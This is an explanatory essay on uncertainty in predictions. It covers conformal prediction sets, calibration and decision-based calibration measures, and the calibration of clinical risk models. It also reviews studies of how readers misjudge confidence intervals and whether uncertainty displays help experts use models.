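The method works because, if the new night is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be correct. For a 95% range, she would need at least 19 calibration nights. With fewer, the required rank would exceed the number of calibration errors,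 and the range would have to be infinite.

For labels, a simple score is 1 minus the model's probability for the true label. If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A skin photo with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.25 for psoriasis, 0.12 for eczema and 0.08 for a harmless mole would get the set {melanoma, psoriasis}. A clearer photo, with 0.97 for one label, would get only that label.

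### What the conformal guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration nights, the true coverage of a particular grower's ranges varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 nights, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

The guarantee is also only an average over all nights, so it may not hold for each kind of night. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5°C on windy nights and 2°C on calm ones, and half of all nights are calm. A single range of about ±1.7°C contains the low 80% of the time overall, but almost 100% of the time on windy nights and 60% on calm ones. Frost is most likely on calm nights, when the range misses the low about 40% of the time.

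Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every individual input only by giving sets too large to be useful. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized". The grower could partly remedy uneven coverage by calibrating calm and windy nights separately, though this divides her data in two. Or she could divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting, which widens the ranges on calm nights if the model has learned that they are harder to predict.

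If conditions change after calibration, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee fails. For example, if the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 1°C to 2°C, an 80% range of ±1.28°C contains the low only 48% of the time. Some versions of the method reweight the calibration cases when it is known how the inputs have shifted, and others widen or narrow the sets as recent outcomes arrive. The second approach suits frost, where the outcome is known by morning, better than cancer recurrence, where the outcome may not be known for years.

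Like calibration, coverage can be achieved by an uninformative prediction, because a set that contains every possible label always contains the true one. A prediction set also does not show which of its labels are more likely. A doctor who sees {melanoma, psoriasis} cannot calculate the expected loss of each treatment, as she could with calibrated probabilities, so she has to decide for herself how to act on the set.

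### Calibration for the decisions people face

The ECE treats all gaps alike, but a gap that harms one user's decisions may not affect another's. With calibrated forecasts of 64% and 2.3%, the grower whose threshold for protecting is a 20% chance of frost protects only after warnings, and her average expense is 450 a night. With forecasts of 90% and 30% on the same nights, she protects every night and pays 2,000, so the miscalibration costs her 1,550 a night. The neighbour who pays 5,000 to protect loses nothing, since his threshold of 50% lies between the two probabilities in both cases.

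A newer group of measures defines miscalibration by its effect on decisions. They rest on a result stated in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025). Whatever the payoffs, a predictor is calibrated if and only if no decision maker who trusts its forecasts could have done better by consistently responding to some forecast value with a different action. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains the resulting measure, the Calibration Decision Loss. It is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the stated probabilities instead of the corrected ones, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

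Calibration also gives a decision maker what *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "no surprises", meaning that the average loss she calculates from the forecasts equals her actual average loss. With forecasts of 64% and 2.3%, the grower expects to pay 450 a night on average, and she does. If she took the yes/no forecast as certain, she would take the same actions but expect to pay only 250. With a forecast of 10% every night, she would never protect, and her expected and actual average losses would both be 1,000.

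Exact calibration at every probability takes a great deal of data to achieve or verify, especially with many possible outcomes. Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average only within the groups of cases that lead to each action. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends it to a wider range of losses. For the grower, the average forecast would need to match the frequency of frost on nights when she protects, and again on nights when she doesn't. If forecasts of 40% and 60% came equally often and were both followed by frost half the time, she would be unaffected. A third grower with a threshold of 55% would be misled by the 60% forecasts.

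Some decision-based measures are hard to estimate from a limited sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduced the first measure that limits the harm to any decision maker and can be estimated at close to the best possible rate. This work is mostly theoretical so far, and reports on clinical models still rely on slopes, intercepts and calibration curves.

### Are the models in use calibrated?

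Many models in use have no published check of their stated uncertainty. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals or patients were using. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them and tested 27% on outside data, and only 13% had been updated since they were introduced. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies.

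Independent tests of a predictor don't always check its stated probabilities. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of the prediction tools that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offers its customers. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, so the model ranked patients by risk less well than advertised. The review pooled only AUROCs, which don't show whether about 10% of patients given a 10% risk develop sepsis.

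The calibration of heart-risk equations depends heavily on the population. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three models in a Chinese cohort of about 79,000 people. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which American guidelines long relied on, overestimated men's ten-year risk by 35%. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's newer set of equations, underestimated it by 29%, although the two ranked the men about equally well. China-PAR, a model built for China, overestimated women's risk by 48%.

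Results for PREVENT in the United States are mixed. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found calibration slopes close to 1 in all racial and ethnic groups among more than 361,000 patients, while the PCE overestimated risk. But *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* cites other studies in which PREVENT underestimated risk in Black patients, veterans, and people with Medicaid or no insurance. It suggests that part of the error comes from treating all deaths from other causes as one category, even though overdoses, suicides and injuries are much more common in some populations than in others. If so, standard recalibration would not fix that part.

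A model can also be calibrated for a different risk from the one a decision depends on. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk among patients who were not taking statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. The older PCE model was more accurate for these patients, except at the highest risks. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, and a model that matches the average outcome of treated and untreated patients together will understate it.

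Ebrahim's simulation suggests that many clinical models would be miscalibrated even in the population they came from. He counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was close to the truth and its intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their ideal values. With 3,000 training patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, TabPFN-3.5, another pretrained network and a form of logistic regression designed for rare events met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples. At a 3% event rate, they met it in 35% to 50%. A third pretrained network, TabICLv2, did much worse, partly because its developers had built in a temperature of 0.9. Resetting the temperature to 1 removed up to about half of the error at 3,000 patients. These criteria are strict, and a model that fails them may still be useful. But 3,000 patients at a 3% event rate include only about 90 events, and many published models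 have fewer.

### Calibration when conditions change

On real data from several populations, Ebrahim found that no model stayed calibrated when the event rate changed, and that recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed the problem. Recalibrating on the original hospital's patients may not be enough. After recalibration, the intensive-care model's slope was 0.90 to 0.98 on new patients from the same source, but 0.72 at the outside hospitals. Its Brier score there improved from 0.174 to 0.088, but its predictions were still too extreme. Few small hospitals could correct this themselves. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

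Recalibrating an image classifier on clean photos can make its confidence less accurate on degraded ones. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photos with noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of severity. Older networks became steadily more overconfident as the images got worse. Newer ones began underconfident, so their confidence came closer to matching their accuracy as it fell. Temperature scaling on clean photos removed this initial underconfidence, and at the highest severity it raised the ECE of one newer network, EVA, by 0.034. The newer networks' apparent robustness was therefore partly luck, because they happened to start out underconfident. It did not carry over when the team retrained the networks on photos of skin lesions, where calibration error again rose along with the number of mistakes.

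Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks used to classify satellite and aerial images. The networks were well calibrated on clear images. Under moderate simulated cloud, their average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and under the heaviest cloud to 15%, while their confidence fell much less. Temperature scaling on clear images made almost no difference: for networks pretrained on satellite data, the expected calibration error (ECE) under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped a little. A more cautious type of classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images. The networks that were best calibrated on clear images were not reliably the best under cloud, so a test on clear images could not have identified which to use. Declining to classify the least confident 10% of images raises accuracy in clear weather, but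 it brought no gain under heavy cloud because the networks were confident in many of their errors.

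## How do experts read an estimate shown without its spread?

A calibrated spread doesn't help readers who never see it or who mistake something else for it. Many scientific charts show an average with an error bar for how precisely the researchers know that average (inferential uncertainty), but not how widely individuals vary around it (outcome variability). Readers who confuse the two will think that a well-measured average makes individual outcomes predictable.

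### Standard error and standard deviation

The standard deviation, σ, measures how much individual outcomes vary. The standard error measures inferential uncertainty, the uncertainty in an estimate. For the average of n independent outcomes, it is σ/√n. Measuring four times as many cases halves the standard error but does not change σ.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) uses an invented sport in which players slide boulders across ice. A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one 104 metres, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and a 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations. The table shows both intervals for different numbers of measured slides, leaving out the small amount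 that error in the estimated average adds to the prediction interval.

| Slides measured per boulder | Standard error (m) | 95% confidence interval (m) | 95% prediction interval (m) | Gap between the averages, in standard errors of the gap | Chance that the special boulder beats a standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.06 | ±6.0 | ±30 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.53 | ±3.0 | ±30 | 1.8 | 57% |
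| 1,000 | 0.48 | ±0.95 | ±30 | 5.8 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | ±0.09 | ±30 | 58 | 57% |

After 1,000 slides, the two confidence intervals are far apart, so the special boulder is almost certainly better on average. But the prediction intervals, 70 to 130 metres and 74 to 134 metres, overlap almost completely. A player with the special boulder still loses 43% of contests against an equally skilled opponent without one, and more measurement will not change that.

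After 25 slides, the difference would not be statistically significant, and some readers would conclude that the special boulder doesn't help, though the same boulder could look like a sure winner after 1,000 slides. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a case in medicine where a nonsignificant result was mistaken for no benefit. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a trial in China added the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir to standard care for severe cases. The confidence intervals for the effects included zero, and the researchers reported no benefit, at a time when no treatment was giving notably good results. The paper also calls the focus on average effects "an entrenched convention in clinical research".

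Error bars for standard errors and standard deviations look alike. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% were not explained. With 1,000 measurements, a reader who mistakes one for the other misjudges the scatter by a factor of about 32.

### What people would pay for a better boulder

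In their first experiment, Hofman and colleagues asked about 2,350 people in the United States to imagine a boulder-sliding contest against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants saw a chart summarizing 1,000 slides each of a standard boulder and a special boulder they could rent, with either confidence intervals or prediction intervals. They stated the most they would pay to rent the special boulder and estimated their chance of winning with it. Someone who only wanted the highest average winnings should pay no more than 17.5 Ice Dollars, since the special boulder adds 7 percentage points to the chance of winning 250.

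On average, participants who saw confidence intervals offered 80 and put their chance of winning at 86%, while those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and put it at 67%. Both groups overpaid, mostly because they overestimated their chances. Their offers roughly fit their estimates, since an 86% chance would justify paying 90 and a 67% chance would justify paying 42.5.

Some participants received a caption that described both kinds of interval, whichever one the chart showed. The gap in prices narrowed, but they still offered 72 after seeing confidence intervals and 54 after seeing prediction intervals. Participants earned a flat fee, and the price slider started at its maximum of 250. Both features may have raised the offers, but they were the same for every group, so they can't explain the differences between groups.

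A second experiment added confidence intervals drawn on an axis wide enough for the prediction intervals, and an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder at a time. Offers averaged 88 with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the wider axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. The drop from 88 to 70 suggests that part of the illusion comes from how large the gap looks on the page.

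Some participants instead saw a special boulder that was 16 metres better on average and would win 76% of the time. With confidence intervals, the average estimate of its chance of winning was only 3 percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder, because many people answered close to 100% even for the weaker one. With prediction intervals or the animation, the average estimate was 10 points higher and close to the true 76%.

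Participants also distributed 100 balls among distance ranges to show where they expected each boulder to land. Every group got the averages about right. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres, but the distributions from people who had seen confidence intervals averaged about 11, while those from the others were slightly too wide, at about 17.5. If everyone had imagined a standard deviation of 11, the weaker special boulder would have won only 60% of the time. But the individual distributions implied chances close to the much higher ones people had stated, so many participants probably imagined far less scatter than the average.

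The experiments show that confidence intervals mislead more than prediction intervals do. Neither experiment included a chart of the averages alone, so they don't show whether readers misread the confidence intervals or ignored them. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) takes the second view, that readers remember the average and forget the rest. It recommends plotting individual points or trajectories without the average, so that readers have no single number to rely on. The results for the animation are consistent with that advice.

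### Doctors, data scientists and professors

Hofman and colleagues tested only laypeople, but they suspected experts would make the same mistake. When they plotted their own results with both kinds of error bar, the effect looked larger to them with standard errors, even though they knew the data were the same.

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. All participants saw the same scientific findings, but some saw charts of inferential uncertainty only, some of outcome variability only, and some of both. They then judged how large and how important the findings were.

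Charts that showed only inferential uncertainty, the most common kind, led even these highly trained readers to significantly overestimate treatment effects. Charts that showed both kinds of uncertainty led to more accurate judgements. Showing the full scatter left participants' other impressions of the results, such as their importance and credibility, about the same on average. Goldstein and Hofman worked on both this study and the boulder study, so the second is not an independent replication.

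Training may not protect people, because even readers who know the sample size have to calculate the standard deviation from the confidence interval. This involves multiplying the width of the bar by the square root of the sample size, about 32 for the boulders, which few readers will do while looking at a chart.

Experts also misread confidence intervals in other ways. Hofman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about confidence intervals. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, finds that misunderstandings of significance tests are widespread even among people with substantial statistical experience. One common error is to believe that a significant result will probably recur in a new study. This research makes Zhang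 and colleagues' result less surprising, but it concerns how people interpret inferential statistics and doesn't test the same confusion.

*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) studied a different task, interpreting charts of social outcomes for different groups of people. Viewers agreed more strongly with explanations that blamed outcomes on people's personal qualities when the chart showed only a dot for each group's average than when it also showed prediction intervals. Hofman and colleagues had speculated about such an effect. If a reader doesn't see how much two groups overlap, a small difference in averages can look like a difference between every member of one group and every member of the other.

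### Facts and chances

One possible explanation is that people treat missing knowledge of a fact differently from chance. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) reviews evidence for this. Its opening example is the 2011 American raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected compound. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55/45, though bin Laden either was there or was not. Whether the raid would succeed also depended on chance, such as equipment failing that night.

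Even young children seem to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In one study, children aged four to six had to predict whether an experimenter would draw an orange or a green block from a bag, by placing trays under doors of those colours. Before the draw, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn the block but not yet shown it, most put a tray under only one. Adults likewise prefer to guess a die roll before the throw rather than after it, although the odds are the same.

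People also tend to talk about epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently, saying "I am 90% sure" about facts and "there is a 90% chance" about random events. Listeners tend to attribute the uncertainty to the speaker's mind when they hear the first form and to the world when they hear the second.

People also make more extreme probability judgements about facts than about future events. Someone confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should give that a probability of 1, while someone confident that Norway's football team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match. In a 1987 study, participants expressed complete certainty more than 15 times as often about general-knowledge questions as about upcoming basketball games.

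The claim that the special boulder slides farther on average is like the claim about France and Spain, and after 1,000 slides it is practically certain. A player's chance of winning the next contest is like the football match. Confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and participants who gave themselves nearly a 100% chance of winning may have applied the near certainty about the average to the next contest. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation, but it fits the better results from animations and prediction intervals, which present each slide as one of many possible outcomes. Fox and Ülkümen note that people use base rates, the overall frequencies of events, more when they see a problem as one of a repeated series.

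### When the average matters

If prediction intervals replaced confidence intervals, readers could barely tell whether the researchers had enough data. The special boulder's prediction interval is about ±30 metres after 25 slides and after 100,000. *Can I trust this paper?* argues that wide error bars on an estimate are the simplest sign of insufficient data. In its example, an effect of 0.1 ± 0.01 standard deviations is small but precisely known, while one of 0.8 ± 0.5 may look exciting but is too uncertain to take seriously.

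The right display also depends on who is deciding. A player renting the boulder for one contest faces nearly even odds. A team manager with 1,000 contests could expect about 570 wins instead of 500, and chance would rarely move that total by more than about 30. She needs to know the average advantage precisely, and the confidence interval shows it. Hofman and colleagues say that their measures suit people making decisions for themselves better than policymakers, who may care about the average over a large group. They warn that replacing every confidence interval would lose valuable information, and they plot most of their own results twice, once with each kind of bar.

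### Software that always gives an answer

Diagnostic software often shows neither kind of uncertainty. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had used AI in practice. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A recurring complaint was that AI produces an answer even when a physician would remain undecided or consider several possibilities, which can give an unjustified impression of certainty.

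Another radiologist expected AI to detect nearly every cancer but also to highlight many things that are not cancer. A highlighted area, like a yes/no frost forecast, gives a physician no probability to weigh against the consequences for a particular patient. The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also least trusted its answers.

Trainees described a similar problem with language models. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany, all of whom used AI. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs. But seven said that doctors might accept an answer uncritically because it sounded plausible, and three of them admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. Some blamed isolation, since a general practitioner often has no colleague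 at hand to question the answer. One trainee said that noticing a wrong answer takes some knowledge, so doctors may be least able to check the model when they most want its help.

These are small groups of volunteers describing their own impressions, and the Belgian interviews dealt partly with a tool that did not yet exist. The interviews show that some doctors notice the missing uncertainty, but they don't show whether noticing it improves their diagnoses. The boulder researchers knew what their own charts showed, but the effect still looked larger to them with the shorter bars.

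### From scientific findings to model predictions

The boulder experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues used summaries of scientific findings, so they apply most directly to reports of how well a model performs. Suppose a classifier is right for 85% of 10,000 test patients. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 84.3% to 85.7%, which looks reassuringly narrow, but the classifier is still wrong for about one patient in seven. Testing it on a million patients would narrow the interval to less than a tenth of a percentage point either way, but would not make the classifier more accurate.

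The same confusion could arise with a prediction for one person. Suppose five models all predicted a grade average between 3.0 and 3.1 for Lola, the child in the Fragile Families study whose average was predicted to be 3.04. That range would look like a forecast of her grades, but it would show only how closely the models agree. The winning model's typical error was 0.59, and Lola's actual average was 3.75. Displaying the models' disagreement as the uncertainty could therefore lead readers to make the mistake that Zhang and colleagues found among experts, though their experiments did not test such a display.

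Other features of these experiments make it harder to predict from them how people will use a model. Participants judged findings from a chart and did not see how individual cases turned out, but people who soon learn the outcome of each prediction can work out a model's usual error themselves. Doctors also have information about their patients that a model lacks, and may discount a prediction for that reason. Finally, a bare prediction has no error bar to misread. The dot plots in *Dispersion vs Disparity* come closest to bare predictions, but they showed averages for groups, and viewers were explaining past differences rather than deciding what to do about one person.

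## Does calibrated uncertainty make a model more useful to experts?

An expert who receives a prediction usually already has an opinion, so she has to decide how far to revise it. A calibrated uncertainty estimate should help her judge how much weight the prediction deserves. Several experiments have found that people do better when a prediction comes with good uncertainty information, but the gains over a bare prediction are small, and most participants were laypeople.

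### Weighting two opinions

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need 60 days of rehabilitation, and a specialist expects 80. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors:

combined estimate = (m/σ_m² + e/σ_e²) / (1/σ_m² + 1/σ_e²)

Here m and e are the model's and the expert's estimates, and σ_m and σ_e are the standard deviations of their errors. If both standard deviations are 10 days, the weights are equal and the best estimate is 70. If the model's is 20 and the expert's is still 10, the model's estimate gets a fifth of the weight and the best estimate is 76.

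The combined estimate has a typical error of 7.1 days in the first case and 8.9 in the second, both lower than the specialist's own 10. But if the model's standard deviation is 20 days and she doesn't know it, she may average the two estimates. Her typical error is then 11.2 days, which is worse than if she had ignored the model.

An expert can get much of the benefit from knowing only how accurate the model is on average. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 days for half of the patients and 20 for the other half. By giving the model the same weight for every patient, she can cut her average squared error from 100 to 71. If she also knows which patients are harder to predict, she can cut it to 65. Knowing the uncertainty for each patient helps more when difficulty varies more. With standard deviations of 5 and 30 days, a fixed weight cuts her error to 82 and separate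 weights cut it to 55.

The two sets of errors are rarely independent. For example, neither the model nor the specialist can foresee that a patient will fall on the ward. Suppose such events contribute a variance of 75 to the errors of both. When the model's standard deviation is 20 and hers is 10, the remaining variance is 325 for the model and 25 for her. The model should then get 7% of the weight instead of 20%, which makes the best estimate 78.6. If the shared variance were 100, which is all of hers, the model should get no weight. The total spread is enough for someone who acts on the model's forecast alone, but a specialist who combines it with her own judgement also needs to know how much of that spread comes from events she can't foresee either.

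### What the expert knows and the model doesn't

An expert may know some of what the model treats as noise. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between experts who have information that the model lacks and experts who don't. An expert without extra information can safely act on a calibrated probability as if it were the true one, but she has little to add. Statistical models have tended to outperform people on average in such settings, so automation would probably produce the best decisions. A hospital may still want a doctor to make the final decision for liability reasons, and it then has to get her to rely on the model.

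If an expert has information the model lacks, a calibrated probability can lead her to a worse decision than her own knowledge would. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The doctor notices that 20 patients look acutely ill, which their records don't show, and 18 of them have the disease. Among the other 80, only 12 do. Treating a patient costs 20 and leaving the disease untreated costs 100, so she should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. If she relies on the model, she treats all 100 patients at a cost of 2,000. If she treats only the 20 who look ill, the total cost is 1,600, made up of 400 for treatment and 1,200 for the 12 cases she misses.

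To do this, she has to know that the risk is 90% for patients who look ill and 15% for the rest, and she can't derive either figure from the model's 30%. Hullman and colleagues suggest a forecast that is calibrated for every combination of the model's prediction and the expert's. For example, among patients to whom the model gives 30% and the doctor 80%, the forecast should match the share who have the disease. This requires a record of what doctors predicted before they saw the model's answer.

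Hullman and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of scoring experiments by how often people's final answers were correct. A doctor who acts on the most probable diagnosis has decided well even if a less probable one turns out to be true. Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary referral. Most of the experiments below use this score, so they don't test whether uncertainty helps people account for how serious each mistake would be.

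### Probabilities compared with bare predictions

The early evidence comes from weather forecasting. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) cites four papers from 2008 to 2013, two of them by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and co-authors. It summarises them as finding that people make better decisions when given well-calibrated probabilities, such as a chance of rain, than when told only whether it will rain. The cost-loss model predicts the same, since each person can compare a probability with her own threshold for acting. One of the four papers is a survey of the American public and another studied "nonexperts", so they provide little evidence about professionals.

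In their own test of machine learning predictions, Marusich and colleagues recruited 445 people online and gave each 40 descriptions of individuals from one of three data sets. Participants judged whether each individual earned a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. Some got no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a probability. The model was right on about 88% of the income cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases. Participants learned the correct answer after every case.

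Seeing the prediction greatly improved participants' accuracy. Adding the probability improved it further, but by much less, and this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants who saw probabilities also had the best-calibrated confidence in their own answers and took no longer to respond.

The probabilities were better than a real system could reliably produce. To produce them, the researchers ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. They then used the true answers to choose between ways of doing this, which nobody can do for a new case. As a check on quality, they showed that the cases with poor Brier scores were the ones the model got wrong. But any classifier would pass that check, because the Brier score for a single yes/no case is above 0.25 exactly when the model gives the true answer less than a 50% chance. The check therefore doesn't show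 that the displayed probabilities would warn people about mistakes.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of displaying the uncertainty. Participants saw either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. The researchers expected the distributions and the dots to work better, but found no meaningful differences in accuracy or calibration.

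Seeing probabilities made people better at using the model, but nearly everyone in both experiments would have scored at least as well by copying its predictions. In the first experiment, 2 of the 150 people who saw only predictions beat the model, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw probabilities. In the second, 34 of 600 did. Hullman and colleagues would expect this, because the people and the model had exactly the same information.

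### How should anyone use a prediction set?

Hullman and colleagues describe the best use of a conformal prediction set as underdefined because the set doesn't rank its labels. Two sensible people can act differently on the same set.

Suppose a doctor knows that half of her patients with a certain rash have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma. For a new patient, a method with 95% coverage gives her the set {psoriasis, melanoma}. Referring carries a loss of 40 and missing a melanoma a loss of 100, so she should refer if the chance of melanoma is above 40%. Whether she refers depends on how she interprets the set.

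| How the doctor reads the set | Chance of melanoma | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her old odds between the two diseases and gives the set a 95% chance of being right | 32% | No referral |
| Treats both diseases in the set as equally likely | 50% | Referral |
| Prepares for the worst disease in the set | Not needed | Referral |
| Looks up how often melanoma followed this set in past cases | Whatever the records show | Depends on the records |

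The last method is best for someone who has only the set, but few doctors will have seen enough cases to use it. Preparing for the worst is optimal in a narrower sense. Hullman and colleagues cite a result showing that it best protects someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit her loss in all but a small share of cases. Such caution may suit a doctor deciding about a dangerous disease, but it would be wasteful for minor choices.

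Interviews show that people use prediction sets in different ways. Some participants in an image-labelling study decided on a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first to narrow down what to look for. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that made a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Hullman and colleagues suggest that a set may also save effort, since few people could consider a thousand possible labels for every image.

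### A trial of conformal sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether a set of suggested labels helps people more when its size varies than when its size is fixed. In their main trial, 450 participants identified everyday objects from photos taken at awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion expressed in an online comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set, which varied in size.

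The researchers matched coverage, so the conformal sets and the three-label sets contained the right label about equally often. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 labels for photos, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names. On all three tasks, people who saw the conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw three labels, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people without help. They weren't consistently faster.

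Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label, which occur when the model is confident. A follow-up on emotions used a less efficient method whose sets averaged 2.8 labels instead of 2.5. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% accuracy of people who always saw three labels. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, so accuracy fell because fewer sets had only one label.

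Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people use the uncertainty conveyed by a conformal set's size. However, the trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it doesn't show that a conformal set is more useful than a point prediction. On emotions, always copying the model's top answer would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people with conformal sets. On names, copying would also have beaten every group. People did add something on the photos, where all three groups, even the one without help, beat the model's 83%.

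The results on photos also show how a model can mislead its users. The model recognised some objects poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, and people who saw its prediction sets tended to do worse on those objects than people without help. Participants were told only the average coverage over all objects, so they had no warning that the sets were less reliable for these.

### Nine physicians and an uncertainty map

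In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), Duan, Wang and colleagues tested practising physicians. Their model outlines the infected area on spinal MRI scans, which surgeons use to plan how much tissue to remove. They estimated the model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and coloured each part of the scan by how uncertain the prediction was there.

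Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans with the model's outline. For half the scans, they also saw the uncertainty map. With the map, on average, their trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The three most junior physicians gained the most trust, but three people are too few to show that seniority was the reason.

The study didn't measure how accurate the physicians' judgements were, so these results don't show that they made better decisions. Using the model better would mean trusting good outlines more and bad ones less, which an average over all scans can't show. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher when they saw the map, 3.7 against 3.4, although the map didn't change the outlines. This suggests that some of the extra trust came from having a map rather than from what it showed.

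On 50 scans from two other hospitals, the model tended to be wrong in the areas where the map showed high uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Five of the scans that the physicians reviewed had clearly wrong outlines, and the map highlighted the errors in four. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the physicians noticed. The faster review could mean that they focused on the doubtful areas, or that they looked less carefully everywhere, which would be dangerous. The study also had no group that read the scans without the model, so it can't show whether the outlines helped.

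### Information that people leave unused

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's information reaches people's decisions. They define the value of information as how much an ideal user, who knows how the information relates to the outcome, could improve her expected score by using it. They apply the same measure to people's decisions. If people have incorporated the model's information into their decisions, an ideal observer who saw only those decisions could recover most of that value.

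They applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the model's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have contained if people had repeated the model's answer.

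People can still contribute. In the videos, they underused a flickering face as a clue more than the model did, but the model underused another visible feature more than they did. Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with five image models' predictions of the result of a blood test related to heart disease. The reports and each model contained information about the result that the other lacked. But the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing the models' predictions and weren't trying to predict the blood test, so this shows only a potential gain from combining them.

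People may use more of a model's information if they can see where it has information they lack. Guo and colleagues asked 421 Americans to guess house prices, then revise their guesses after seeing a model's estimate. One model used two facts about each house that were disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. Another was equally accurate but used only the facts participants understood. People's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, so the extra information barely helped by itself.

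A standard explanation of how each fact had moved the estimate didn't make the better-informed model more useful, as errors fell by 5.9 points with the explanation and 6.0 without it. When the display also highlighted the facts that gave the model an advantage over people, errors fell by 6.9 points. Like a stated uncertainty, the highlights showed participants when to give the model more weight. But they weren't measures of uncertainty, and the researchers had to collect people's unaided guesses in advance to produce them.

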